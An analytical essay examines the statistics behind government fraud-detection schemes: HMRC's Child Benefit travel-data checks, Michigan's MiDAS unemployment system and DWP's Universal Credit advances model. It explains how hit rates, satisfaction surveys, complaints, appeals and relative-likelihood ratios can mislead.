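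The "nearly three-quarters" may have been the pilot's rate before appeals. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that claimants later overturned about 14% of the pilot's findings of ineligibility. Adding the overturned findings to the 2,245 gives roughly 2,600, or 71% of enquiries. Successful appeals could also explain why the pilot's savings fell from £17 million in HM Treasury's *Child Benefit* (2025) to £15 million in the National Audit Office's figures.

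### Claimants who never replied

HMRC's count of ineligible claimants includes people who did not reply. Under the rollout's rules, HMRC ended the claim of anyone who missed the deadline to reply, and the published outcomes don't separate these people from those it found, based on evidence, to be living abroad.

Marks told the January hearing that the people in the 5,600 open enquiries had not responded to calls or letters, and that HMRC therefore deemed them to have left the country. Between the end of December and the end of February, HMRC closed about 9,500 cases and found roughly nine in ten of them ineligible. If most of the 5,600 still did not respond, they make up more than half of the final 9,300. This estimate is rough because the January figures contained errors.

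Failure to reply is reasonable evidence of ineligibility, because a family that has moved to Spain may never see a letter sent to its old address in Leeds, while a family still in Leeds will probably notice that its money has stopped. But some eligible people also miss letters, or give up when asked for bank statements and medical records. The successful appeals in the pilot show that some findings of ineligibility were wrong, and HMRC's count for the rollout fell from 9,600 to 9,300 as it included the results of reviews. An eligible person who neither replies nor challenges the decision stays in the ineligible total, which raises both the hit rate and the savings.

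### The £60 million, the £366 million and the 14:1

HMRC estimates gross savings from the rollout at £60 million, from about 9,500 ineligible claims. That count includes about 500 claims that the National Audit Office lists as unresolved because the claimants had asked for a review. The savings average about £6,300 a claim, and the average family receives about £1,930 a year. If all the savings are future payments, HMRC is assuming that each claim would have run for a little over three more years.

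The National Audit Office doesn't report what duration HMRC assumed. Three years is plausible, because HMRC may have no contact with a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday. But some parents would have reported the move sooner, and other checks would have caught some of the rest. HMRC could test its assumption by checking how long the claimants it caught had already been away.

The £366 million is a projection for the five years to 2029–30 and assumes that HMRC will identify about 75,000 non-compliant claims. The 75,000 appears to be scaled up from the pilot, since the pilot's rate of 2,245 in 200,000 would give about 77,000 in 6.9 million families. If so, any error from counting eligible people as ineligible because they didn't reply to the pilot was scaled up too.

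HMRC had expected to save £128 million in the first year from 20,475 ineligible claims. It fell short because it opened fewer enquiries and found fewer ineligible claims than planned. HMRC told the National Audit Office that it expected the longer-term benefits to stay broadly unchanged, but in September 2026 Marks told MPs that savings would be lower than the original estimate of about £350 million.

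The 14:1 return is projected savings of £389 million divided by costs of £28 million, both of which include some other Child Benefit compliance work. The government usually expects at least 3:1 from projects of this kind. Halving the assumed duration of wrong payments would still leave a return of about 7:1, well above that minimum. But the ratio predates the extra work of correcting the rollout, which HMRC has not yet costed.

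The ratio of total savings to total costs also leaves out what eligible families spent. Including their time would probably not change it much. If all 14,156 families had spent ten hours on the problem, at £20 an hour, the cost would be £2.8 million, less than a twentieth of the £60 million. The greater harm was to families who couldn't manage without the money for several weeks, which the ratio measures poorly. HMRC backdated the payments it restored, but it couldn't tell the National Audit Office how long families had waited on average.

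### HMRC's reasons and the restart

HMRC estimates that fraud and error cost £270 million in 2024–25, or 2% of Child Benefit spending, mostly because claimants had not reported changes in their circumstances. The alternative to using travel data was to ask every family to reconfirm its eligibility periodically, which would inconvenience millions of people to find a much smaller number living abroad. This is a good argument for using travel data to decide whom to ask, and the National Audit Office encourages HMRC to keep trying such methods, but the argument for stopping payments before asking is much weaker.

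HMRC initially explained the lower hit rate by saying it had let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. The National Audit Office agrees that this probably lowered the standard of evidence. Some ineligible claimants may therefore have kept their benefit, in which case the true hit rate was higher than 38%. But the phone calls and the lenient payroll check would explain the whole drop from the pilot's 54% only if about 3,800 of the 14,156 people HMRC cleared were ineligible. HMRC has not published evidence of errors on that scale. The five-year search is another likely cause, because it could pick up people who had lived abroad and since returned. Moving the payroll check can't explain this drop, since both percentages include the payroll cases.

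HMRC restarted the programme in March 2026 and restored the payroll check as the first step. Claimants now have a month to send evidence before HMRC suspends payment, and another month before it decides whether to end the claim. The Home Office has added ferry and rail records. HMRC also excludes people from Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland, because many had flown out and come home across the land border without leaving a record. In the first rollout, it opened enquiries into 826 claimants in Northern Ireland and eventually confirmed that 744 of them were eligible.

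HMRC opened 50 new enquiries a week at first, and had opened almost 4,100 in total by 27 July. Marks reported that almost half of the 650 or so closed cases were ineligible, compared with 39% in the first rollout. This comparison favours the new process, because HMRC now removes payroll cases before it opens an enquiry. Without those cases, the first rollout's rate was also about half. The clearer improvement is that eligible families who reply in time keep their payments while HMRC checks. About 84% of the new enquiries were still open in July, so the hit rate could still rise or fall a lot.

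## Satisfaction scores, complaints and appeals

An agency can calculate a hit rate from its own case files, but satisfaction scores, complaint counts and appeal results depend on people answering a survey, complaining or challenging a decision. Those who do may have had a very different experience from those who don't.

For complaints, the relationship is

observed complaints = harmed people × the chance that a harmed person complains + unfounded complaints.

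Complaint counts alone don't show how many people an agency harmed, because not every harmed person complains. Suppose an agency receives 120 complaints in a year and 20 are unfounded, meaning they came from people it treated correctly. If half of all harmed people complain, the other 100 complaints represent 200 harmed people. If only one in a hundred complains, they represent 10,000. The agency can identify the unfounded complaints by investigating them, but it can't use its complaints file to learn what share of harmed people complain, because the file includes only those who did.

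A low number of complaints can mean that few people were harmed, or that few of those harmed complained. People can't complain about a mistake they don't know about, and many who do know will decide that complaining isn't worth the effort. Trends are ambiguous for the same reason. An agency that moves its complaints form to a more visible page may receive more complaints even in a year when its decisions improved.

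### Surveys that most people don't answer

Suppose 20% of an agency's users answer a survey, and 87% of them say they are satisfied. Those satisfied respondents make up about 17% of all users. The 80% who didn't answer could all be dissatisfied or all be satisfied, so the true share of satisfied users is between about 17% and 97%.

If the response rate is *r* and the satisfied share among respondents is *s*, the satisfied share among everyone surveyed is between *rs* and *rs* + (1 − *r*). The width of this range is 1 − *r* regardless of how people answered, so sending the survey to more people doesn't narrow it if the response rate stays at 20%.

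The two ends of the range are possible but unlikely. The true share of satisfied users would be 17% only if every satisfied user answered and just 3% of dissatisfied users did. It would be 97% only if every dissatisfied user answered and just 18% of satisfied users did. People often skip surveys because they are busy, whether or not the agency treated them well, so both groups probably include many who don't answer.

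A more realistic calculation starts from how much likelier one group is to answer than the other. If satisfied users are *k* times as likely to answer as dissatisfied ones, then

true odds of being satisfied = odds among respondents / *k*,

where the odds are the satisfied share divided by the dissatisfied share. If both groups are equally likely to answer, the true share is 87%. If satisfied users are twice as likely to answer, it is 77%, and if they are half as likely, it is 93%. Even if they are five times as likely, 57% of users are satisfied. So a figure of 87% is decent evidence that most users are satisfied, even with a low response rate, unless the two groups differ enormously in their willingness to answer.

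It's hard to guess whether satisfied or dissatisfied users are more likely to answer a satisfaction survey. Angry users may answer in order to complain, while those who gave up halfway may never reach the survey. An agency could find out by telephoning a random sample of the people who didn't answer. It could also check whether people it refused make up the same share of respondents as they do of the cases in its own records.

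### The Social Security caller survey

The 87% in this example is real, but the 20% response rate is invented. In the year to September 2025, 87% of people who answered a survey question after calling the US Social Security Administration said the agency had resolved their issue on first contact. The agency's Office of the Inspector General reports this figure without a response rate, so outsiders can't calculate the bounds.

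The survey also left out callers served only by automation, which handled 35 million calls that year, compared with 33 million handled by employees. If every caller who spoke to an employee had answered the survey, and 87% had said their issue was resolved, that would be about 29 million resolved calls out of 68 million. Automation could have resolved anywhere from none to all of its calls, so the overall share of calls resolved could be anywhere from 42% to 94%. This range excludes the roughly 25 million calls that ended without service.

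The agency collects feedback on its automated services through a survey on its website, which covers every way of contacting it. People who telephone because they have trouble using the website are unlikely to fill in the survey.

If the 87% holds for everyone who spoke to an employee, about 4.3 million calls still ended with the issue unresolved, although some callers will account for several of them. The timing of the survey may inflate the result. A caller who hears that a stopped payment will restart next week may reasonably say that the issue is resolved, and learn only later that the payment hasn't arrived.

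### Complaints and compensation at HMRC

When the National Audit Office examined HMRC's Child Benefit checks, HMRC pointed to low numbers of complaints and compensation payments. By April 2026, HMRC had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation, or about £63 each. It had also cleared 14,156 people whose payments it had suspended. If all 51 belonged to that group, about one in 280 of those cleared received compensation.

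HMRC didn't count complaints about this programme separately. The complaint level it described as low covered all its Child Benefit compliance work, where a rise caused by one programme is harder to see. When the problems emerged in autumn 2025, HMRC saw no increase in complaints about Child Benefit overall. But the telephone calls it handled about the programme rose from the equivalent of 4% of open enquiries a week in mid-September to 19% by early November. HMRC learned of the problem from these calls in mid-October.

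Families whose payments had stopped had more reason to call than to file a formal complaint. A call could get the payment back, whereas a complaint took more effort and might achieve nothing further. Calls are still a crude measure, because ineligible claimants also call and one family may call several times.

The compensation figure adds little to the complaint figure. HMRC offered compensation to people who could show financial loss or distress, and told the National Audit Office that complaints were a main factor in deciding who received it. HMRC expected to pay little more because no complaints were outstanding. Anything that discouraged people from complaining would have lowered both figures.

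Some of the reassurance is probably justified. HMRC apologised and backdated the payments it restored, so a family that had savings and missed one payment may have wanted nothing more. But the figures would look the same if other families had paid overdraft charges and didn't know they could claim them back, or didn't think £63 was worth more paperwork.

### How Michigan's MiDAS found fraud

Appeals provide stronger evidence than complaints because a judge outside the agency examines the decision. They also demand more of the person, who has to know about the decision and act before a deadline. Michigan's unemployment insurance system is unusually useful to study because the state later reviewed the fraud findings that nobody had appealed, so they can be compared with those that were appealed.

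Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) on 1 October 2013. The fullest account of how it worked is in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, in a lawsuit brought by five people whom the agency had found guilty of fraud. State law defines fraud as an overpayment caused by an intentional and material misrepresentation.

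MiDAS compared the wages employers reported with the weeks in which people had claimed benefits. Employers reported wages by quarter. If an employer didn't break them down by week, MiDAS spread the total evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks. Suppose someone earns $5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter, loses the job and correctly claims benefits for the other nine. MiDAS would assign $400 to every week, so those nine weeks would look like weeks of undeclared work.

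The agency's notice to one plaintiff listed wages of exactly $733.45 for every week from early April to late June 2014. The agency demanded $4,706 in repayment and a penalty of $18,824. The identical amounts suggest that the figures were averages, although she later admitted fraud in a settlement during her bankruptcy.

After flagging a case, MiDAS sent the person a questionnaire with two questions. One asked whether they had intentionally given false information. The other asked why they believed they had been entitled to benefits, and offered a list of answers that included "I needed the money". Anyone who chose that answer, or who said that someone else had filed the claim or reported for them, received an automatic finding of intentional fraud, even if they had denied giving false information intentionally.

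People who didn't return the questionnaire also received a fraud finding. They had 10 days to reply if they used the agency's website and 14 if they used the post. According to a US Department of Labor report that the court cites, most of the automated fraud findings the department examined were made because people hadn't returned the questionnaire.

Staff took part in many cases. They could open an investigation, enter a reply or make the finding themselves, but they used the same decision rules as the software. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC and CSG* describes how consultants advised the agency to overcome staff reluctance to find fraud, but also proposed that the software only recommend decisions for an examiner to review. They also advised the agency to make clear that answering the questionnaire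 wasn't optional. The new form didn't tell people that silence would lead to a fraud finding, and unlike the old one, it gave no facts about the allegation.

### Notices that people didn't see

MiDAS could review claims from the previous six years, so it sent questionnaires to many people who had long since stopped receiving benefits. If they had chosen electronic correspondence, the questionnaire went to their account on the agency's website. Someone who had been back at work for two years had little reason to log in, and the general email telling them to check the account didn't mention fraud or their eligibility.

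Paper questionnaires went to the last address on file. When the post office returned letters as undeliverable, the agency didn't record that the address was out of date, and MiDAS kept using it. One plaintiff called the agency in December 2014 and gave the address of a homeless shelter. Her questionnaire had gone to her previous address, and the agency never resent it. The agency found her guilty of fraud the following month. She says she learned of this when it took her tax refund.

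After a fraud finding, MiDAS sent two notices with the same title and form number but different contents. Neither explained why the agency thought the person had acted intentionally. People had 30 days to appeal, and the notices didn't mention that the agency could accept a late appeal for good reason. After that, MiDAS billed them for the overpayment plus a penalty, which was four times the overpayment for amounts of $500 or more. Interest accrued at 1% a month. If people didn't pay, the agency took their tax refunds and then part of their wages.

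Missing one letter could therefore lead to a fraud finding and also prevent the person from appealing it. The court found that many people learned of their cases only after the deadline.

However, not everyone who failed to appeal had missed the notice. One plaintiff admitted deleting the agency's emails, and somebody logged in to her account 22 times between the questionnaire and the fraud finding. The court saw strong evidence that the system's procedures were unfair, but it refused to let the five plaintiffs represent everyone affected, partly because it would have to establish separately what each person had known.

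### The 8%, the 93% and the 47.5%

Three widely cited error rates for MiDAS each cover a different group of fraud findings. The agency's final review, in August 2017, produced three more error rates.

| Rate | Fraud findings covered | Number of findings | Who re-examined them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% upheld | Findings that people appealed | not given | Judges |
| 93% reversed | Automated findings reviewed by January 2017 | 22,427 | The agency |
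| 47.5% reversed | Findings with some staff involvement, reviewed by May 2017 | 14,454 | The agency |
| 85% reversed | Unappealed findings made by computer, final review | 40,195 | The agency |
| 44% reversed | Unappealed findings that the computer began and an investigator took over, final review | 22,589 | The agency |
| 70% reversed | All unappealed findings, final review | 62,784 | The agency |

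The 8% comes from the Michigan Auditor General's audit, *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS)* (2016). Associated Press (2017) reported that 64% of the appeals over alleged misrepresentation ended in dismissal and that judges sent another 22% back to the agency to reconsider. The remaining 6% or so were presumably the reversals and modifications that FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016) lists. A judge who returns a case to the agency hasn't decided that the person was honest, although FOX 17 describes all of the other 92% as "presumed innocent".

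FOX 17 also reports that judges sided with the agency in only 21% of appeals that didn't involve fraud, so much of the agency's poor record wasn't specific to fraud findings. The agency may have made poor decisions of every kind, or people may have mostly appealed when they had a strong case.

The 93% comes from the agency's own review, in which it overturned 20,965 automated findings and upheld 1,462. The Associated Press attributes the result to Sander Levin, the member of Congress who asked for the review. Michigan Public's *State review* puts the total number of fraud cases the system flagged at 53,633, so the agency's review covered about 42% of them.

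Later accounts often omit that limit. Carr writes in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that the system's error rate "reached 93%" between 2013 and 2015, but doesn't give the number of cases or mention that the rate covers only the automated ones.

The 47.5% comes from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's progress update, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). By May 2017 the agency had reviewed about half of some 28,000 cases that MiDAS had identified but in which staff had played some part. It upheld 7,582 findings and reversed 6,872.

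The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published the final figures in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The business association SBAM puts total reversals at 43,928, which matches the 70% in WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). This is the best single figure for the findings that nobody appealed, because it covers all of them and doesn't depend on how the agency defined automation.

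That definition seems to have changed. In May the agency described roughly 50,000 cases, more than 20,000 of them automated. In August it counted 62,784 cases, of which 40,195 (64%) were resolved by computer. At another point, according to the court, the agency estimated that only 14.8% of fraud findings from the period might have been automatic.

These numbers are less contradictory than they look, because many cases passed back and forth between software and staff. An employee might open a case in the afternoon and MiDAS might make the finding that night. The August category may include cases that the agency had earlier counted as having staff involvement, so the drop from 93% to 85% doesn't reliably measure any improvement in the later decisions.

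### What a reversal meant

The agency's review tested whether a fraud finding could stand, which is a different question from whether the person had been entitled to the money. In most of the reversed cases, the agency said, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. In the batch that produced the 47.5% figure, the agency decided there had been no overpayment in only 5% of reversals.

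Wage averaging was the reason for 72% of the reversals in that batch. The Department of Labor had ruled it out as a basis for fraud findings. The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and many employers didn't. In another 15%, staff had managed to contact the person and obtain new information. In 7.5%, the information was already on file but had arrived after the decision.

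The reviewers also overturned every finding that rested only on failure to reply. The 93% is a fair measure of wrong decisions, because the law required evidence of intent and the agency had penalised people without any. It is not an estimate of how many people were honest, since some of those cleared may have committed fraud.

The review could also miss errors. The plaintiff who had moved to the homeless shelter won a late appeal in May 2017, after the agency had reviewed her case.

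Refunds measure the harm in Michigan about as poorly as compensation does at HMRC. The agency owed a refund in only 13% of the reversals in the staff-involved batch, often because it had never collected the penalty. People who were owed nothing had still had a fraud finding and a debt against their names. By January 2017 the agency had repaid $5.4 million to 2,571 people, although it had overturned almost 21,000 findings. The final refund total was put at more than $20.8 million. Carr reports that a separate lawsuit over the damage to people's finances ended in 2024 with a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people.

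### From the people who appealed to everyone else

Few people appealed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency counted 4,955 fraud cases from the period that ended through the appeals process, alongside the 62,784 that nobody appealed. That is about 7% of the total, even though most of the penalties were several times the disputed amount. (The two counts add up to 67,739 cases. The court refers to 67,740 "individuals", which is probably a count of cases, because the agency put the number of people at 49,910.)

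Challenge rates are low elsewhere too. The appeal rate for the UK's Personal Independence Payment is also 7%, and at least 5% of the people HMRC found ineligible in the first rollout of its Child Benefit checks asked for a review.

The rate at which judges overturn appealed decisions can't safely be applied to decisions that nobody challenged. In Michigan, 92% of appealed findings did not survive intact. Applying that rate to the 62,784 unappealed findings would predict about 57,800 wrong ones, almost a third more than the 43,928 the agency reversed.

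Counting only successful appeals is the opposite mistake. If the audit's 92% applied to all 4,955 appealed cases, about 4,600 findings failed on appeal, which is less than a tenth of the roughly 48,500 that failed in total.

These totals also give a rough estimate of who appealed. If every finding that didn't stand counts as wrong, people appealed about 9% of the wrong findings and 2% of the sound ones. People with a wrong finding were between four and five times as likely to appeal, as one would expect if they had some idea of whether they had a good case. The difference might have been larger if everyone had received the notices, because many of the people who missed them had wrong findings and didn't know they had anything to appeal.

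Most agencies never review the decisions that nobody appeals, so an outsider has to guess how much likelier people are to appeal when the decision is wrong. The formula for satisfaction surveys also applies here, with wrong decisions in place of satisfied users. Depending on the guess, a reversal rate of 65%, as in the Personal Independence Payment tribunals, is consistent with either a very bad system or a fairly good one. If people are equally likely to appeal against right and wrong decisions, 65% of all the decisions open to appeal are wrong. If they are five times as likely to appeal against wrong ones, the share is 27%, and if they are 20 times as likely, it is about 8%.

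The formula also assumes that every reversal corrects a mistake. The Michigan agency pointed out that people often bring new facts to a hearing. A decision that was reasonable on the evidence then available can be reversed because of them. From the claimant's side, though, the original decision was wrong, and the agency may not have asked clearly for the evidence.

Comparing reversal rates between years can also mislead when the rates cover different cases or outcomes. In the 12 months to September 2016, after the agency had stopped making automated fraud findings, judges reversed or modified 41% of its decisions. The large drop from the audit's figures doesn't necessarily show that decisions improved, because the 41% covers every kind of case and apparently leaves out dismissals and cases that judges sent back, which together made up 86% of the fraud appeals in the audit.

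Still, the number of successful appeals gives an approximate minimum for the number of wrong decisions, and a reversal rate as high as Michigan's is a good reason to check a sample of the cases that nobody appealed. The judges' reasons are also worth reading, since one faulty step in a system can affect thousands of people in the same way.

Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a Detroit Free Press report based on the agency's records, quotes several of these rulings. From spring 2014, judges were dismissing fraud allegations because MiDAS hadn't used information people had already given the agency. In one case, the agency's scanning system had stored a man's faxed form in a separate database that MiDAS couldn't read. He appealed and won, but the same problem could have affected anyone else who faxed a form.

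## Relative figures published without the rates behind them

Michigan's unemployment agency eventually published how many fraud findings it had reviewed and how many it had reversed, so anyone can calculate the reversal rate. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has mostly published ratios for the model that screens requests for Universal Credit advances. Its main measure is relative likelihood, which is one group's rate divided by a comparison group's rate. An outsider who sees only a relative likelihood of 2 can't tell whether the rates are 2% and 1% or 80% and 40%.

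Universal Credit is the UK's main benefit for people of working age who are out of work or on a low income. New claimants who need money before their first payment can ask for an advance, which they repay later. In the year to March 2025, DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion, or about £570 each. The model estimates how likely a request is to be fraudulent. DWP trained it on past fraudulent requests, according to the barristers' magazine Counsel, and the model flags new requests that score above a threshold. An employee reviews each flagged request and decides whether to pay.

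### How the figures became public

DWP introduced the advances model in 2021, after the National Audit Office reported about 100,000 suspected fraudulent requests in 18 months. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee recommended that DWP report every year on how such tools affected protected groups and vulnerable claimants. *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*, by the legal charity Public Law Project, expressed disappointment with the response. DWP's annual report mentioned a fairness analysis of the model and said the results did not "present any immediate concerns", but DWP didn't publish them.

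In 2024 the charity obtained an 11-page fairness analysis under freedom of information law. The analysis showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. DWP also went to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret, according to *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, a press release from the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch.

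DWP published the full assessment that campaigners had been asking for, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), in July 2025. It gives ratios for several groups in the year to March 2025, but not the number of requests the model flagged, the number staff refused, or a hit rate for any group.

In December, DWP's most senior official, Peter Schofield, gave MPs some absolute figures (*DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, 2025). Over three years, the model had identified about 7,000 requests that staff then refused, and had directly saved less than £5.0 million. DWP added the model to the government's algorithm register the same month, but the entry, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, leaves out how often the department uses it.

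Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, puts the savings at no more than about £1.6 million a year. DWP did not clarify whether the savings had exceeded the cost of building and running the model. Trendall also reported that DWP planned to describe its retraining of the model in an "effectiveness assessment". DWP wrote to the Public Accounts Committee about that assessment on 10 July 2026, and the committee published the letter (*Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026) on 3 September.

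### Two ratios for each group

The fairness assessment compares groups on the share of their requests that the model flagged and on their hit rate. DWP calls differences in the first "risking disparity" and differences in the second "outcome disparity". In each comparison, it divides a group's rate by the rate of the group that made the most requests, which for age was people aged 35 to 44.

The model was 2.80 times as likely to flag claimants aged 55 to 65 as those aged 35 to 44, but its flags on the older group were only 0.58 times as likely to be correct. Both differences increase the number of wrong flags on older claimants.

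Suppose the model flags a share *q* of requests from the comparison group, with a hit rate of *p*. Wrong flags then make up *q*(1 − *p*) of that group's requests. For the older group, the flag rate is 2.80*q* and the hit rate is 0.58*p*, so wrong flags make up 2.80*q*(1 − 0.58*p*) of requests. Dividing one by the other removes *q*:

relative burden of wrong flags = 2.80 × (1 − 0.58*p*) / (1 − *p*).

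The ratio depends on the unknown hit rate, *p*, but not on the unknown flag rate. The older group's burden is about 3.1 times the comparison group's if *p* is 0.2, and 4.0 times if *p* is 0.5. The table applies the same formula to every group in the assessment. In each row, *p* is the hit rate of the group named in the second column.

| Group | Compared with | Relative likelihood of a flag | Relative likelihood that a flag is correct | Relative burden of wrong flags, *p* = 0.2 | Relative burden of wrong flags, *p* = 0.5 |
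|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 | 59 | 87 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
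| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The very high figures for people aged 66 and over come from an unusual group that made up 0.1% of the requests in the data. People that age can claim Universal Credit only through a younger partner or after moving from the older tax credits.

DWP treats it as a good sign when a group's flagging and refusal ratios are both above 1 or both below 1. If the model flags a group more often and is also right about it more often, DWP infers that the extra flags reflect a higher rate of fraud in that group. It classed the result for couples as good because the model flagged them less often than single people and staff refused a smaller share of their flagged requests.

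But a flag on a couple was only about a quarter as likely to be correct as a flag on a single person. If 20% of flags on single people were correct, about 5% of flags on couples were, and couples were wrongly flagged about as often as single people despite being flagged less often overall. If more than roughly 21% of flags on single people were correct, couples were wrongly flagged more often. DWP's rule can't detect this because it checks only the direction of each ratio.

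For non-UK nationals, by contrast, DWP judged the two ratios inconsistent and promised to retrain the model, although its flags were correct about as often for them as for UK nationals. Staff may have had good reason to refuse more of the non-UK nationals' requests. They may also have been too quick to refuse them, in which case the two groups' hit rates could match even though more of the refusals of non-UK nationals were mistakes.

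### What counts as a correct flag

The second explanation is possible because a flag is "correct" in these statistics whenever a caseworker refused the payment. If a caseworker refused an honest claimant who couldn't produce a document, the request was recorded as a correct flag and the refusal added to the savings.

The model could have the same problem, because DWP says in its register entry that the model learns from the outcomes of past advance requests. If staff used to refuse one group too readily, the model could learn to flag that group, and the refusals that followed would make its flags look correct. There is no evidence that this has happened, but it would not show up in the two published ratios.

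Claimants can challenge a refusal or ask for another advance. The assessment doesn't report how often they did so or how often DWP then paid, which would give some idea of how many refusals were mistakes. According to the letter to MPs, flags from the model led to about 7,000 refusals in three years, so at most that many were wrongful.

### Characteristics that DWP could not test

Age was the only legally protected characteristic in the analysis. Equality law in Great Britain protects eight others, including disability, race and sex. Universal Credit claimants can choose whether to answer questions about their background. DWP analyses the answers only if at least 70% of the relevant group responded, and fewer than 70% of the people flagged by the model did.

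The 70% rule is sensible because people who skip the questions may differ from those who answer. However, DWP doesn't give the actual response rate. A rate of 65% would still have allowed a rough comparison with a warning attached, but a rate of 20% would have made any comparison nearly useless.

DWP analysed nationality, couple status and reported illness to understand the model better, but warns that they can't stand in for race, marital status or disability. Big Brother Watch had described them as proxies for those protected characteristics. DWP's warning is reasonable, since many couples are unmarried and many illnesses are not disabilities in law, but it also means the ratios can't show that the model is fair to disabled people. People with a particular disability could have a much higher rate even though the ratio for everyone who reported an illness is only 0.37.

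Trendall quotes a harsher criticism from Amnesty International, which argued in evidence to the Public Accounts Committee that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination" while using that limitation to excuse itself from its legal duty. "Untestable" is too strong, because DWP could ask a sample of flagged claimants for the missing information. But this would take time and money, and the model has been in use since 2021.

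### Three times better than a random sample

DWP's main evidence that the model works is also a ratio. It says that in the year to March 2025 the model was 2.9 times more effective than a random sample at finding fraudulent requests. This figure is the model's hit rate divided by the share of requests in the sample that staff found fraudulent.

A screening model can be 2.9 times better than chance and still be wrong about nearly all the requests it flags. If staff would refuse 1% of all requests as fraudulent, they would refuse about 3% of those the model flags, so 97 of every 100 flags are wrong. If they would refuse 30% of all requests, they would refuse 87% of the flagged ones, so only 13 of every 100 flags are wrong.

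It is also unclear what the random sample was. DWP describes taking a random sample of requests that the model rated low risk and combining it "in equal proportions" with a random sample of high-risk ones. The natural reading is that half the combined sample was high risk and half was low risk, but then the result of 2.9 would be impossible. Let *h* be the share of high-risk requests that staff refuse and *l* the share of low-risk ones. The share refused in a half-and-half sample is (*h* + *l*)/2, so the comparison gives

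*h* / ((*h* + *l*)/2) = 2*h* / (*h* + *l*).

This can't be more than 2, and it reaches 2 only if staff refuse no low-risk requests at all. (Chance differences between the sampled high-risk requests and the rest could push it slightly higher, but hardly to 2.9.)

There are two likely explanations. DWP may have sampled equal numbers of high-risk and low-risk requests, then given the low-risk ones more weight so that the result represented all requests. Or "equal proportions" may mean that it sampled the same fraction of each group, say one request in a hundred, so most of the sample would be low-risk. Either way, the 2.9 would be a fair comparison with checking requests at random. A sentence on the weighting would have shown which method DWP used.

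### What the hit rate could have been

If the sample did represent all requests, the official fraud estimate gives a rough ceiling for the hit rate. DWP puts fraud and error in advances at between £0 and £60 million for 2024–25, or up to 7.5% of the £0.8 billion paid. If 7.5% of requests were fraudulent, a model 2.9 times better than chance would have a hit rate of about 22%. At the middle of the range, £30 million, the hit rate would be 11%.

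The true ceiling could be higher or lower. The official estimate is a share of money, while a hit rate is a share of requests. If fraudulent requests were half the size of honest ones, 7.5% of the money would be about 14% of the requests, and the ceiling would rise to about 40%. The estimate also covers only the fraud that got past DWP's controls. The model's own refusals are too few to matter much, but other checks may have stopped far more fraud. If those checks stopped as much as got through, that alone would also raise the ceiling to about 40%, and the two adjustments together would raise it to about 70%. However, the £60 million includes honest errors, which would lower the ceiling.

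The official range is itself uncertain. Schofield told MPs that DWP does not run random checks to measure what share of advance requests is fraudulent and instead infers the amount from its wider fraud statistics.

A floor for the hit rate follows from the result for people aged 66 and over, who were 49.24 times as likely to be flagged as people aged 35 to 44. Since the model can't have flagged more than 100% of the oldest group, it can't have flagged more than about 2% of the comparison group (1/49.24). Multiplying 2% by the other age ratios gives maximum flag rates of between 2.3% and 5.7% for the remaining groups. People aged 35 to 44 made the most requests, so whatever the mix of ages, the model flagged at most about 4% of requests overall. The oldest group is small, so its ratio is a poor guide to other years, but the limit holds for the year DWP analysed.

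Big Brother Watch says the model scores almost a million requests a year. If so, it flagged at most 4% of them, or about 40,000. Staff refused an average of about 2,300 flagged requests a year, which implies that at least 6% of flagged requests were refused. That minimum would be lower if refusals in 2024–25 were below the three-year average.

On these assumptions, the hit rate was probably between 6% and 22%, so 78 to 94 of every 100 flags were wrong, which would be roughly 8,000 to 38,000 wrong flags a year. The 20% column in the table of groups is therefore more realistic than the 50% column, and people aged 55 to 65 were wrongly flagged about three times as often as those aged 35 to 44.

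The limit on flags also means the model can have caught only a small share of the fraud. If it flagged 4% of requests and was 2.9 times better than chance, it found at most 12% (4% × 2.9) of the requests that staff would have refused. It rated the remaining 88% or more low risk, though other controls may have stopped some of them.

DWP says the model "contributed to more than halving" the scale of advances fraud, but Schofield attributes most of the reduction to the department's controls as a whole. That fits the model's direct savings of under £1.7 million a year, which are small next to the £67–100 million a year implied by the National Audit Office's 2020 figures. The model may also deter some fraud, which would not appear in the count of refusals.

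### DWP's case for the model

A low hit rate is less worrying here than it was in the Child Benefit checks, because a flag usually harms an honest person much less. HMRC stopped payments that families were already receiving, and some waited weeks to get them back. DWP reports that flagged requests approved by staff were delayed by a median of one day, whereas requests that no fraud control picked out were typically paid the same day.

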